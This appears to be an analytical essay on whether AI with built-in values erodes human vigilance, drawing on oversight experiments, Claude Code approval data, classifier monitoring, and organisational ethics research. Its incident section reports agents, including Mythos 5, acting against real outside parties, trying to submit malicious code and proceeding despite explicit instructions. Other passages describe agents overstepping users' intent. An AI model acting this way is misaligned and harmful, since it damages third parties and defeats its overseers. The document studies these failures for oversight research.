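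This is some evidence against the idea that people relax when they hear that an AI is fair. Even a contrast as strong as a reassurance versus a warning made no detectable difference to how often people followed the advice. But people who hardly use an AI's advice have little room to rely on it less after a warning. The two AIs also gave different recommendations, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of the description. And twelve quick choices are too few to reveal the gradual relaxation that people worry about when a model is in daily use.

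Professionals who decided alone somewhat favoured women. Those with the fair AI favoured neither sex, and those with the discriminatory AI favoured men, as the AI did, even though they had read a warning that this could happen. Following the AI would have earned most of them more money, so some may have understood the warning and decided that the pay mattered more.

The fair AI didn't reduce bias over nationality. Professionals overrode it to choose the kind of applicant they already preferred, and both Italians and Germans tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. A lender that relies on its officers to correct an AI therefore also has to consider that they might introduce their own biases. EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the study for the European Commission, concludes that human oversight alone isn't enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

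Gaudeul and colleagues later interviewed 13 participants. These professionals saw themselves as representing their employer, and put the company's interests first when those conflicted with their own idea of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI. An officer who thinks this way might notice what is happening to the carers and still not think it her place to object.

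### Trust in an AI that seems moral

Most other research on AI with apparent values measures whether people like or trust it. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, by largely the same team as the experiments on loan teams, consumers thought better of companies that used an AI instead of a human to uphold their ethical rules. A bank that used an AI scored 5.2 out of 7, and one that used a human scored 4.2. Participants were also less likely to suspect the AI of ulterior motives. The researchers had told them that the bank tied its executives' pay to its profits, which would make most people suspicious of a human in the job.

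In another of these experiments, some participants learned that the human or AI in charge had previously put profit before ethics. Their interest in buying the company's shoes fell by about 1.3 points on a seven-point scale, whether a human or an AI was in charge. So evidence of misconduct counts against an AI even when people see AI as impartial, although participants still thought it had fewer ulterior motives than a human with the same record. The participants in these experiments were shoppers and bank customers, who have no duty to check anything. At most, the results suggest that customers might put less pressure on a lender to keep humans involved.

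People may defer more to an AI that shares their values. In *How does Value Similarity affect Human Reliance in AI-Assisted Ethical Decision Making?* (Narayanan, Yu and colleagues, 2023), people decided who should receive a kidney, with advice from an AI whose values were either similar to theirs or different. The AI with different values changed more decisions overall, presumably because it disagreed more often. But when the AI disagreed with them, people were more likely to change their decision if its values were similar to theirs. An officer who cares about fairness might find it hardest to overrule a model that seems to share that value.

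People may not want an AI to act for them even if it shares their values. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured the values of 121 people and showed them three chatbots whose advice matched those values in different ways. When people chose which chatbot to consult about a dilemma, their most common choice, at 40%, was the one that argued from their values but recommended the opposite decision. For new tasks, they turned down all three chatbots 12% of the time when the task was to give advice and 38% of the time when it was to act on their behalf. These choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that people become more cautious as an AI gets more control, even when it reasons as they would.

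People's stated trust can also be a poor guide to what they do. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), participants discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot designed to flatter them. Labels warning of the flattery made participants see the chatbot as slightly less moral, but had little effect on how much its advice swayed them. If praise works like warnings, calling a lending model "ethical" could improve loan officers' opinion of it without changing how they check its work. None of these experiments tested a certificate from an outside body, which might carry more weight than a vendor's own description.

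### Which measures come closest to moral vigilance

Felt responsibility may motivate all four acts of moral vigilance, but it is not one of them. It can be a misleading substitute for measuring them, since the people who felt least responsible in the drone experiment made the fewest mistakes. The slider in the loan-team studies is even further from measuring vigilance, because it records how people assign blame after the harm is done.

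Time spent is a better sign, because an officer can't check a file she hasn't opened. But it doesn't show what she was looking for. Dell'Acqua's recruiters spent 50% longer on each application when they had the worse AI, and were about three percentage points more accurate than recruiters working alone. Approval rates from real products have a similar weakness, because someone may approve a request after careful thought or without reading it.

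The number of errors people catch comes closest to measuring moral vigilance, if the errors are moral ones. The Dell'Acqua and West Point studies counted mistakes on tasks that had a correct answer. Gaudeul and colleagues measured whether people ended up discriminating, so I would give their results the most weight, even though the choices were artificial and the sums of money small. But their participants knew from the instructions which AI might lead them to discriminate. The lender's officers would have to discover for themselves that the model was turning carers away, and none of these experiments tested whether people can do that.

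## How people check AI systems already in use

Records from real products cover months of work in which a careless approval can destroy the overseer's own files, whereas people in the laboratory oversaw an AI for a short session with little at stake. Anthropic has published such records for Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software on a programmer's computer. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked permission by default before running a command or changing a file. The programmer who answers oversees the agent and is often its deployer too, since she also decides what it works on and how much it may do without asking.

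### Approving almost everything

Claude Code users accepted 93% of its requests for approval in March 2026, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% by August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic attributes these high rates to "approval fatigue", in which people who see many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve.

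The percentages alone can't establish that. If one request in a hundred were dangerous, a programmer who checked every request carefully and refused only the dangerous ones would approve 99%. The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. Anthropic doesn't say whether it calculated both figures the same way, and its models improved in the meantime, so there may have been fewer requests worth refusing.

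Users' settings are better evidence. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking. About 5% allowed every command, and another 43% had rules broad enough to have nearly the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks completely off. These users paid less attention and also gave the agent more power. That would be risk compensation if they did it because the agent seemed safe, but they may just have been tired of approving commands.

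People look harder at plans than at single commands. When Claude sets out what it intends to do and asks for approval, users reject 39% of its proposals, compared with 3% of its requests to run a single command. Users may have shifted their vigilance to where it does more good. The fortieth request to run a routine command is hardly worth reading, but a programmer can judge a plan in a minute, and correcting it early saves hours of wasted work.

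I think this is partly right, but a rejected plan may only reflect a preference for a different design, and Anthropic doesn't report why users rejected plans. A sensible plan can also go wrong in the details. In one incident Anthropic logged, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (outdated copies of some code), and it tried to delete copies on a shared server when she may have meant only those on her own machine. At our lender, a manager who reads the lending policy closely would notice a rule against employment gaps, but if the model started penalising gaps without such a rule, somebody would have to read the refusals for her to find out.

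### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Experienced users check AI agents differently from beginners. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work, which ends when the agent finishes, asks something or is interrupted.

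Anthropic sees this as a sign of "active monitoring", in which people stop approving each step and watch for trouble instead. The news site The Decoder was less convinced, writing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

Some of the increase in interruptions follows directly from the drop in approvals, because a user who approves every step can object at the prompt and has little need to interrupt. Suppose, to simplify, that people interrupt only in sessions without prompts, and that all sessions have the same number of turns. Beginners would then interrupt 25% of the turns in those sessions (5 ÷ 20), and experienced users at most about 22% (9 ÷ 40). Experienced users would be no more watchful than beginners, but would have more sessions in which interrupting was the only way to object. If people instead interrupt equally often in both kinds of session, experienced users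 do step in more. Anthropic doesn't report interruptions separately for the two kinds.

Anthropic mentions two other explanations. The default settings pushed beginners towards approving each step, and experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more human input. People who reach 750 sessions liked the agent enough to keep using it, so the figures don't necessarily show how any one person changed.

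The main reasons people interrupt Claude have little to do with ethics. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% of them, people supplied missing technical information or corrections, and in 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The other reasons Anthropic lists are that users had enough help to continue alone, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about what they wanted. These five reasons cover 68% of the interruptions, so the rest could include moral objections. But programming raises few obvious moral questions, so the absence of moral objections from the list doesn't mean that people would overlook a moral problem.

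The agent also prompts some of the checking. On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, so in this case a built-in disposition brings people in. This helps little when the agent is confidently wrong, because it then has no reason to ask.

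Among businesses that build their own products on Claude, human involvement seems to decline as tasks get harder. Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 87% of Claude's actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones, such as searching for unknown security flaws. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when there was none. Approving each step is less practical when a task has hundreds of steps, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean that these businesses trust Claude more with difficult work.

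### Would people notice a dangerous command?

Anthropic tested whether people read the requests they approve by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers used Claude Code in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the research company replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

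Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. Anthropic then compared them with "auto mode", in which a separate AI model (a classifier) judges the agent's actions in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The full comparison can be worked out from the overlap Anthropic reports.

| | Tester blocked the command | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked the command | 137 | 800 |
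| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

In the lender calculation, we assumed officers catch the same share of whatever the model misses. These testers did worse, catching about 15% of the commands that the classifier also blocked but only 5% of those it let through. Adding their judgement to the classifier's would have raised the total blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. Six is a small number, but the commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

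Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, while the classifier did equally well throughout. This looks like automation complacency, since all the earlier requests were ordinary. However, people who click quickly get through more requests, so the drop may partly reflect a larger share of fast clickers late in sessions.

The testers had no projects of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users, but knowing they were under evaluation could have made them more careful. Even if ordinary users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch fewer than half as many as the classifier did.

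Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result because it sells Claude Code, and the announcement that contains the test also promotes auto mode as a way to leave the agent working for hours. Users at business customers that adopted auto mode completed about 25% more code changes. Anthropic also chose to compare the classifier with a typical person clicking through requests. In March, its engineers had been more cautious. In their test, an earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. They wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviews every action.

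In most of the misses examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. An attentive user has an advantage in such cases because she knows what she meant to allow.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Another AI model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions where people approved actions manually and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The percentages also don't apply to sessions in general, because the sample contained only flagged ones.

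Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and small-team plans from 14 August, but still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. The system returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The user then has to judge approval requests in a session that has already gone wrong, perhaps after seeing hardly any for weeks.

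The test supports the reply that less human scrutiny can be an acceptable tradeoff for dangers the classifier covers, because the testers were already paying so little attention that they had little vigilance to lose. The test can't show whether Claude's reputation for good values made them inattentive, because everyone used the same agent and nobody received a different description of it.

### Asking an AI for moral verdicts

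*Who's in Charge?*, the study of moral deference mentioned earlier, deals more directly with values. Its four researchers, two of them from Anthropic, examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. An AI classifier rated how far each user deferred to Claude's moral judgement. "None" meant Claude helped users clarify their own values, while "severe" meant they systematically relied on its moral judgement, for instance by saying they trusted only its ethical guidance. According to Anthropic, about 1 in 70 conversations was rated mild, 1 in 210 moderate and 1 in 2,100 severe.

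These ratings measure "value judgment distortion potential", the researchers' term for the chance that an AI's values will override a person's own. They found no confirmed case in that week's conversations. But they could confirm a case only if the user expressed some recognition of the harm in the same conversation, and someone who gradually adopts Claude's standards may never notice.

In conversations rated moderate or severe, nearly all users had asked for a verdict and few argued with it. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so a developer can't rely on complaints to find the problem. Among conversations that users rated, the share with moderate or severe potential for distorting users' values, beliefs or actions rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic doesn't know why, though different kinds of people may now be leaving ratings.

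Asking an AI for moral advice is not in itself a failure of vigilance, just as asking a priest or a friend is not. The researchers worry about the answer replacing the person's own thinking, and they don't think giving the AI good values solves this. They argue that an AI which "substitutes its own value judgments for the user's, however well-intentioned" risks disempowering that person.

Open requests for moral verdicts seem to be rare at work. The researchers found moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in only about 1% of those about business and finance. The lower rate may be less reassuring than it looks, because a loan officer who refused loans to carers without considering whether it was right would leave no conversation to rate. An officer who asked Claude about it would at least have noticed the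 moral question.

### Doctors who had to work without their AI

Data from medicine, unlike the software records, show how well people performed before they had an AI and how well they performed without it afterwards. Doctors examining the bowel with a camera look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Their detection rate is the share of patients in whom they find at least one.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI for spotting growths in the colon at the end of 2021. From then on, according to The Hospitalist, examinations were randomly assigned to be done with or without the AI. The study included only examinations done without it, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

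In a study of 1,443 patients, Budzyń and colleagues found that the share of patients in whom doctors working without AI found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after the doctors had been exposed to AI. HMP Global Learning Network gives a margin of error of 1.6 to 10.5 points for the drop, and reports that exposure to AI was still associated with a lower rate after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

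Every centre in the study received the AI, so something else that changed over those months, such as workload, may have contributed. The random assignment doesn't rule this out, because it began only when the AI arrived.

The title calls the problem deskilling, but three months seems a short time to lose a skill that takes years to learn. The researchers partly blame reduced effort, and think AI can leave clinicians "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it, Scientific American reports. The result surprised Romańczyk, who suspected overreliance, according to Fortune (2025). The test for deskilling described earlier requires taking away the AI and giving the doctors a strong reason to look carefully, but here they only worked without the AI.

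These doctors relied on the AI for visual detection, not moral judgment. The result is still relevant to built-in values because the decline appeared in examinations where the AI was off. If the same thing happened at our lender, officers who had come to check small loans less carefully might do the same with mortgage applications, which the model doesn't handle. Nobody has tested whether moral attention declines in this way.

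### An instruction that seemed unnecessary

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran seven models through a simulated hacking challenge, with 122 runs in total. In ten of the runs, agents acted against real people or organisations outside the test. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code accepted into a real open-source project. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

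UK AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and given the agents internet access to measure the most the models could do. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had no live monitoring designed for the test, so its general security monitoring raised the alarm only afterwards. Open internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time but no longer is, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

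The agents had no specific instructions against using the internet this way or deceiving people. UK AISI says it had not been clear "that such instructions were necessary" for models with alignment training. It also admits that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable.

The missing instruction looks like a small example of crowding out, since the model's training seemed to make it unnecessary. AISI specialises in the risks of AI, so this can evidently happen even among experts. The decision about internet access is a less clear example, since people may have considered earlier models safe because they were less capable, whatever their values. AISI would probably have switched off the filters anyway, as this was common practice in tests of what models can do.

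The explanation is also a single sentence, written after things had gone wrong. The two reviews that followed in the autumn add little about reliance, because both were meant to explain the model's conduct. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) focuses explicitly on the model's alignment, and Anthropic's assessment has the same aim.

One result from Järviniemi and colleagues bears on AISI's assumption. In simulated replays, Mythos 5 often continued the attack in circumstances where, when asked separately, it answered that doing so would harm real people. A deployer who had checked its values by asking about them would have been wrongly reassured. When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack to the summary of its earlier work, Mythos 5 still went ahead in three of 25 replays, compared with every replay that had the same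 background information but no such instruction.

Three other incidents that Anthropic disclosed that summer are less informative about reliance. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that Claude models reached the internet in those incidents because somebody had misconfigured the test environment. A configuration error isn't evidence of what anyone thought of the models' values.

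AISI partly credits people for the lack of serious damage, and says that in several cases the outcome depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". The maintainer who refused the code was judging a stranger's contribution, and no developer had told him or her that its author had good values. AISI now takes a similar attitude to the models it tests. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that test environments must prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

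### Trust in skill and trust in values

Apart from AISI's explanation, none of these records shows why people relaxed. The log contains the same click whether a programmer approves a command unread because she thinks Claude is too skilled to get it wrong, because she thinks it would never do something she'd object to, or because she wants a break.

The difference matters because people should check for different problems depending on which kind of trust they have. Anthropic's engineers distinguish an honest mistake, in which the agent misjudges what a command will affect, from overeagerness, in which it understands the user's goal but does more than the user allowed. They treat outside manipulation and a model with goals of its own as further dangers. Someone who trusts only Claude's skill should still watch for it overstepping its instructions, and someone who trusts only its values should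 still look for mistakes. Anthropic's approval rates combine all of these dangers, and the test with planted commands recorded only whether people blocked the commands.

Researchers could learn more from an event that changed what users knew about Claude's values but not about its skill at writing software, which is roughly what AISI's disclosure on 4 August 2026 did. If users had been relying on Claude's values, they should have become more careful over the following days, especially with commands that affect other people, but if they had been relying on its skill, their approvals should have changed little. Anthropic could check its own logs for such a change, though it would have only ten days of data before it made auto mode the default and most new sessions on the affected plans stopped asking for approval.

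## How ethics rules and certificates change conduct in organisations

When a lender buys an AI model with built-in values, paperwork usually comes with it, such as a fairness certificate from the vendor, a policy on responsible use and a box for officers to tick on every refusal. The lender adopts this paperwork to keep staff vigilant, but it can also change what they think they are deciding. An officer who used to ask whether it was fair to refuse a carer may now ask only whether the paperwork is complete.

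### How a moral question becomes a procedural one

In *Ethical Breakdowns*, Bazerman and Tenbrunsel (2011) describe "ethical fading", in which the way people approach a decision stops them from seeing its moral side. Their main example is the Ford Pinto, a small car of the 1970s whose fuel tank could leak and catch fire when another car hit it from behind. Ford's engineers discovered the danger in crash tests before production began. The company put a price on a redesign, lawsuits and lives, found that paying off the lawsuits would be cheaper than a redesign, and went ahead with the original design. Pinto fires killed or injured more than two dozen people before the recall.

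Bazerman and Tenbrunsel suspect that few of the executives thought they were acting unethically, because they had treated the matter purely as a business decision. They are guessing what people thought decades earlier, and their article also contains a simpler explanation, that people were afraid to speak up. One company official said that anyone who told Lee Iacocca, a senior executive closely involved in the launch, about the flaw would have been fired. People who keep quiet out of fear may still have noticed the moral problem.

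Experiments give better evidence. *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation* (Tenbrunsel and Messick, 1999) reports three studies of dilemmas in which people chose whether to cooperate. People cooperated less when there was a weak penalty for not cooperating than when there was no penalty. The second study suggested that the penalty led people to see the choice as a business decision rather than an ethical one. The third supported the idea that whether people consider the size of the penalty depends on which kind of decision they think they are making.

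Suppose a factory's pollution filters cost $100,000 a year to run. A manager who thinks polluting is wrong may run them even though nobody would punish her for switching them off. Now the government introduces a fine of $500,000 but catches only one offender in ten. If the fine leads her to think only about money and no longer about whether polluting is wrong, she compares the $100,000 cost with an expected fine of $50,000 and switches the filters off.

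*How The Prospect of Fault Influences Managers' Compliance* (Sooy, 2016) used a similar pollution scenario and one about disclosing bad news to investors. The 480 experienced participants could break the rules, meet the minimum requirement, or go further at their own expense. Some expected only a fine for a violation, while others expected to have to admit fault as well. When the penalty fell on the managers themselves, those who would have to admit fault were more likely to see compliance as an ethical choice, and they complied more often and more fully. When the penalty fell on the firm, participants already tended to see an ethical choice, and having to admit fault made no further difference.

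A formal rule can therefore keep people thinking about whether their conduct is right, if breaking it means admitting they did wrong. At our lender, a manager might pay more attention if breaking the rule meant telling carers she had treated them unfairly than if it meant her department lost a little money.

Weak procedures can also displace people's own efforts. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes a laboratory test of a reporting system in which punishment for misconduct was mild and hesitant. Almost nobody reported anything, and misconduct was more frequent than without the system. The researchers think the system may have crowded out people's own motivation to follow the rules. They also warn that such systems can make a company look compliant when misconduct is common.

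People who follow a rule may still lose sight of its purpose. Wechsler, in *Institutional Corruption Conference IV*, reports a talk in which Tenbrunsel said that compliance systems focus people on the wording of standards instead of their objectives, so they start looking for loopholes. For instance, if a rule requires officers to open every refused application, an officer can comply in two seconds without reviewing it.

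### The day-care fine

A well-known case of a penalty that backfired comes from day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) recorded how many parents collected their children late at ten centres over 20 weeks in 1998. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child whose parent came ten or more minutes late. They dropped the fine at the start of week 17. The table shows the average number of late arrivals per centre per week, calculated from the published figures.

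| Weeks | Centres that introduced the fine | Centres that never had a fine |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 5–16, during the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Late arrivals roughly doubled at the centres that fined parents for them, and stayed high after the fine ended. Most parents were still punctual. Each centre had about 34 children, and so about 170 pick-ups a week.

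"A Fine Is a Price" takes its title from one explanation, that parents came to see the extra time as a service they could buy instead of an imposition on a teacher. Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation that doesn't require any change in parents' morals. The contract had never specified what would happen to parents who were often late, so they may have feared something serious, such as losing their place. The small fine suggested that nothing worse would happen. Parents tested this by coming late more often, and had no reason to stop when even the fine was removed.

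Either explanation could apply to a lender. Suppose officers used to read refusals partly because they didn't know what would happen if an unfair one got through. If the auditors check only for signed forms in the first annual audit, the officers learn that nobody looks at anything else. Dropping the forms the following year would not bring back their earlier caution.

Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019), in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, tried to separate the price explanation from the alternatives. They paid participants in advance for a task. Anyone who failed to do it kept the money but left a partner with extra work. A fine paid to the partner had no effect on average performance, because people who usually cared about others did less of the work while more selfish people did more. When the fine went to the experimenter instead, and so could no longer look like payment to the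 partner, the people who cared about others became more likely to do the work.

In *Fee vs Fine*, a different experiment on penalties, people had the chance to take money. When there was a penalty, some took more and others stopped taking any. A charge paid beforehand reduced the total amount taken, but an equal charge afterwards had no significant overall effect. This might be a reason to make a lender assess a model before using it rather than punish the lender later, although an assessment is not a fee.

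Large penalties often work as intended. Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote (2001), in *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection*, found that drivers ran far fewer red lights when the fine or the chance of getting caught went up. According to Gneezy and Rustichini, the Israeli fine for running a red light was 1,000 shekels, a hundred times the day-care fine. They expected that a very large day-care fine would keep parents punctual too. People surveyed about an imaginary day-care fine also say they would be late less often, though this is weaker evidence than real parents' arrival times.

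The day-care result therefore doesn't show that formal rules generally make people behave worse. But the laboratory results suggest that a small penalty can have its worst effect on conscientious people, so a lender that introduced one might improve the conduct of its careless officers while making those who already worried about carers somewhat less vigilant.

### Warnings and certificates

Developers often tell deployers about their models' weaknesses, for example in system cards. This should make deployers more careful, but disclosure can also affect the people who disclose. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore studied this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Students estimated the value of a jar of coins that they could see only briefly from a distance, with advice from other students who had examined it closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others if it was high.

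Disclosing the advisers' incentive to exaggerate left advisers better off and the students they advised worse off. Advisers who earned more for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more for high estimates suggested about $20 if the student they advised didn't know about this incentive, and about $24 if the student did. Students who knew discounted the advice, but by too little. Their own estimates averaged about $18, compared with $17 when students didn't know about the incentive and $14 when advisers had no reason to exaggerate.

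The advisers may have exaggerated to make up for how much they expected people to discount their advice. They may also have felt that someone who had been warned could look after herself, which would resemble moral licensing. A vendor that mentions a weakness on page 60 of a system card might similarly feel less obliged to raise it with the lender.

Disclosure had a better effect in later experiments by Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in which advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. Advisers who would have to disclose the conflict were more likely to turn it down, so that they had nothing to declare. A vendor that must publish its fairness results has a similar reason to improve them first, but this incentive applies only to harms that the published tests measure.

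An outside body that certifies a vendor's claims may have a conflict of interest, just as the vendor does. Bazerman and Tenbrunsel describe how credit rating agencies gave their highest grade to low-quality mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. The largest agencies were paid by the companies they rated, and the agency with the laxest standards had the best chance of winning new clients. Bazerman and Tenbrunsel argue that integrity isn't enough to prevent this, because honest people also overlook things they would rather not see. Knowing about a conflict of interest doesn't necessarily reduce its effect either.

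A company paid by vendors to certify their lending models would face the same temptation. The lender might not object, since it also wants the model to pass.

Involving another company can also make outsiders more forgiving. In an experiment by Bazerman and colleagues, some people read about a drug company that raised the price of a cancer pill from $3 to $9. Others read that it sold the drug to a smaller company, which raised the price to $15. Readers judged the original company more harshly when it raised the price itself, even though patients paid more in the other version. But people who read both versions judged it more harshly for selling the drug.

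People may therefore be lenient towards a lender whose certified supplier turned down the carers, unless they can compare outcomes directly. They could do that with the share of carers refused before and after the purchase, but not with the certificate alone.

### Controls that satisfy an auditor

Michael Power, an accounting scholar, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditing had spread far beyond company accounts and become partly a ritual. Auditors can't repeat all the work of a hospital or a university, so they check its systems of control instead. The organisation responds by producing evidence that its controls exist. An audit can then reassure people even though nobody has examined the work itself.

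At our lender, an auditor might confirm that an officer ticked the review box on all 4,000 refusals in a year, but the audit would have the same result if nobody had read them. The lender might even become less vigilant, since the officer who used to phone applicants now has to spend that time on documentation.

Bazerman and Tenbrunsel describe law firms that tried to make their billing more honest by introducing codes for hundreds of activities. Lawyers then had to guess which code applied and how many minutes to enter. People tend to guess in their own favour, so the firms could overcharge clients without anyone intending to. Bazerman and Tenbrunsel give no figures for how often this happened.

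The sociologist Lauren Edelman described a related process in American employment law. The civil rights laws of the 1960s banned discrimination but left unclear what employers had to do to comply. Many employers created equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures. In a 1992 article, *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures*, Edelman argued that these structures demonstrated attention to the law while leaving managers a good deal of freedom. Edelman and colleagues later studied more than a thousand federal court opinions and found that judges increasingly treated such structures as evidence of fair treatment without examining whether they worked.

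This could happen with built-in values if courts or regulators accepted a model's fairness certificate as proof that a lender was fair. The lender would then have less reason to look for the carers, because finding them could only weaken its defence.

Neither Power's argument nor Edelman's research implies that organisations should give up formal checks. An equal opportunity office can start as a symbol and gain influence later, and auditors can examine results as well as procedures. Castilla's research on bonuses suggests that making managers account for both results and procedures can help.

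### An ethics office that can say no

If symbolic offices are common, a lender needs a way to tell whether a vendor's ethics office has any influence. Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade, in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, propose a test based on power within an organisation. On their account, an office has power if it meets three conditions. It helps the organisation cope with uncertainty, such as how a product will affect people. The organisation can't easily replace it. It is also central, meaning that its work connects with that of other departments and the main business would quickly suffer without it.

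Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in March 2019 to advise on issues such as facial recognition, then dissolved it nine days later after criticism of its membership. Its unpaid members would have met four times a year to make recommendations that product teams could ignore. Biddle and colleagues stress that the council's weakness was its position in the company, however thoughtful its members were.

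To apply the test, they suggest asking:

- whether the office issues specific requirements and other departments follow them
- whether it can refuse a project or insist on changes, and has ever done so
- whether its budget and staff are large enough for the work it has to oversee
- whether staff can report problems confidentially and criticise the company freely
- who checks the office itself

They think a company that advertises its ethics office is obliged to answer such questions. If the company refuses, or replies with a link to marketing material, that is some evidence that the office is only for show, though not proof.

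Biddle and colleagues argue that an office with power is never merely symbolic. This seems too strong if their three conditions for power are the only test. Suppose a regulator won't let a vendor sell a model without a certificate from the vendor's ethics office. The office would be hard to replace and essential to the business even if it signed everything. The question about past refusals is therefore more informative than the general definition of power.

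They recognise that even powerful offices can fail, by having too few people for the size of the company, suspending their principles when a deadline approaches, or helping to conceal misconduct. They also accept the objection that a powerless office could do a little good, for example if its posters led a researcher to consider something she would otherwise have missed.

Biddle and colleagues' framework leaves out another risk, which is that other staff could stop thinking about ethics because they trust a powerful and competent ethics office to do it. This would be crowding out inside the company. Loan officers might see the carers' refusals and assume that the office had approved the policy. Biddle and colleagues mention training all staff in ethics and placing ethicists in technical teams as ways to make an office central, and these might also spread the work. But their article is conceptual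 and doesn't test whether offices that meet their criteria produce better decisions.

### A risk score and the decision to deploy

Most of this research concerns rules in general. *The Impact of AI Risk Scores on Business Managers' Ethical Decision-Making* (Domin and Klawitter, 2025) reports one of the experiments closest to the question of built-in values. It tested a formal ethical assessment of an AI system and measured whether managers would release the system.

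They recruited 1,100 people with management experience and analysed the answers of 955. Participants imagined working for a company that builds AI systems for clients. The company had already invested heavily in a system that promised large benefits, but its technical team had found an ethical problem. One group read that the system had "too much ethical risk", and that company policy forbade releasing such systems. The other group read that the system had a risk score of 25%, and that company policy forbade releasing any system with a score above 20%.

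On a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 10 (very likely), the managers without a score rated their likelihood of releasing the system at 4.65 on average, and those with a score at 3.87. The difference is about 0.3 standard deviations. In a separate comparison, there was no significant difference between systems for screening college applicants, job applicants and people claiming government benefits.

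The score seems to have made the breach harder to explain away. Among those without a score, 47% said the main reason for their decision was that the risk was close enough to the company's limit. Only 25% of those with a score gave that reason, even though only they could see how close it was. This is evidence that a formal measure can help people scrutinise a risk more closely, since "too much" is easier to dispute than a score of 25 against a limit of 20.

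The experiment has weaknesses. Domin and Klawitter excluded 145 people who failed checks on whether they had noticed the relevant information. Only people who had seen a score had to pass the check about it, so those who remained in that group may have been more attentive than the other participants. The managers also had no real money or clients at stake. Domin works for IBM, and the research received support from a technology ethics laboratory that IBM funds with the University of Notre Dame.

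The experiment's main limitation as evidence about built-in values is that every system in it exceeded the company's limit, whereas a vendor that advertises a fair model is offering reassurance. If a score of 25% makes it harder to justify releasing a system, a score of 15% may make it easier to stop asking questions, even about harms the score doesn't measure. Domin and Klawitter cite earlier research in which risk scores strongly influenced people's judgements in court cases, and warn companies to ensure that scores reflect the true risk.

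Researchers could test the effect of a reassuring score with almost the same materials. All the managers would read a description of a lending model, with a few figures showing high refusal rates for carers. Some would also see a score of 15%, below the limit of 20%, and the others would see no score. The researchers would count how many managers in each group asked about the carers before releasing the model.

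### What the EU AI Act requires of a lender

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of many AI systems. It classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, unless they are used to detect fraud, so a lender using one in the EU would have to comply.

Some of the duties fall on the provider, usually the vendor, which must design the system so that overseers can understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. The Act also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of "automation bias", a tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

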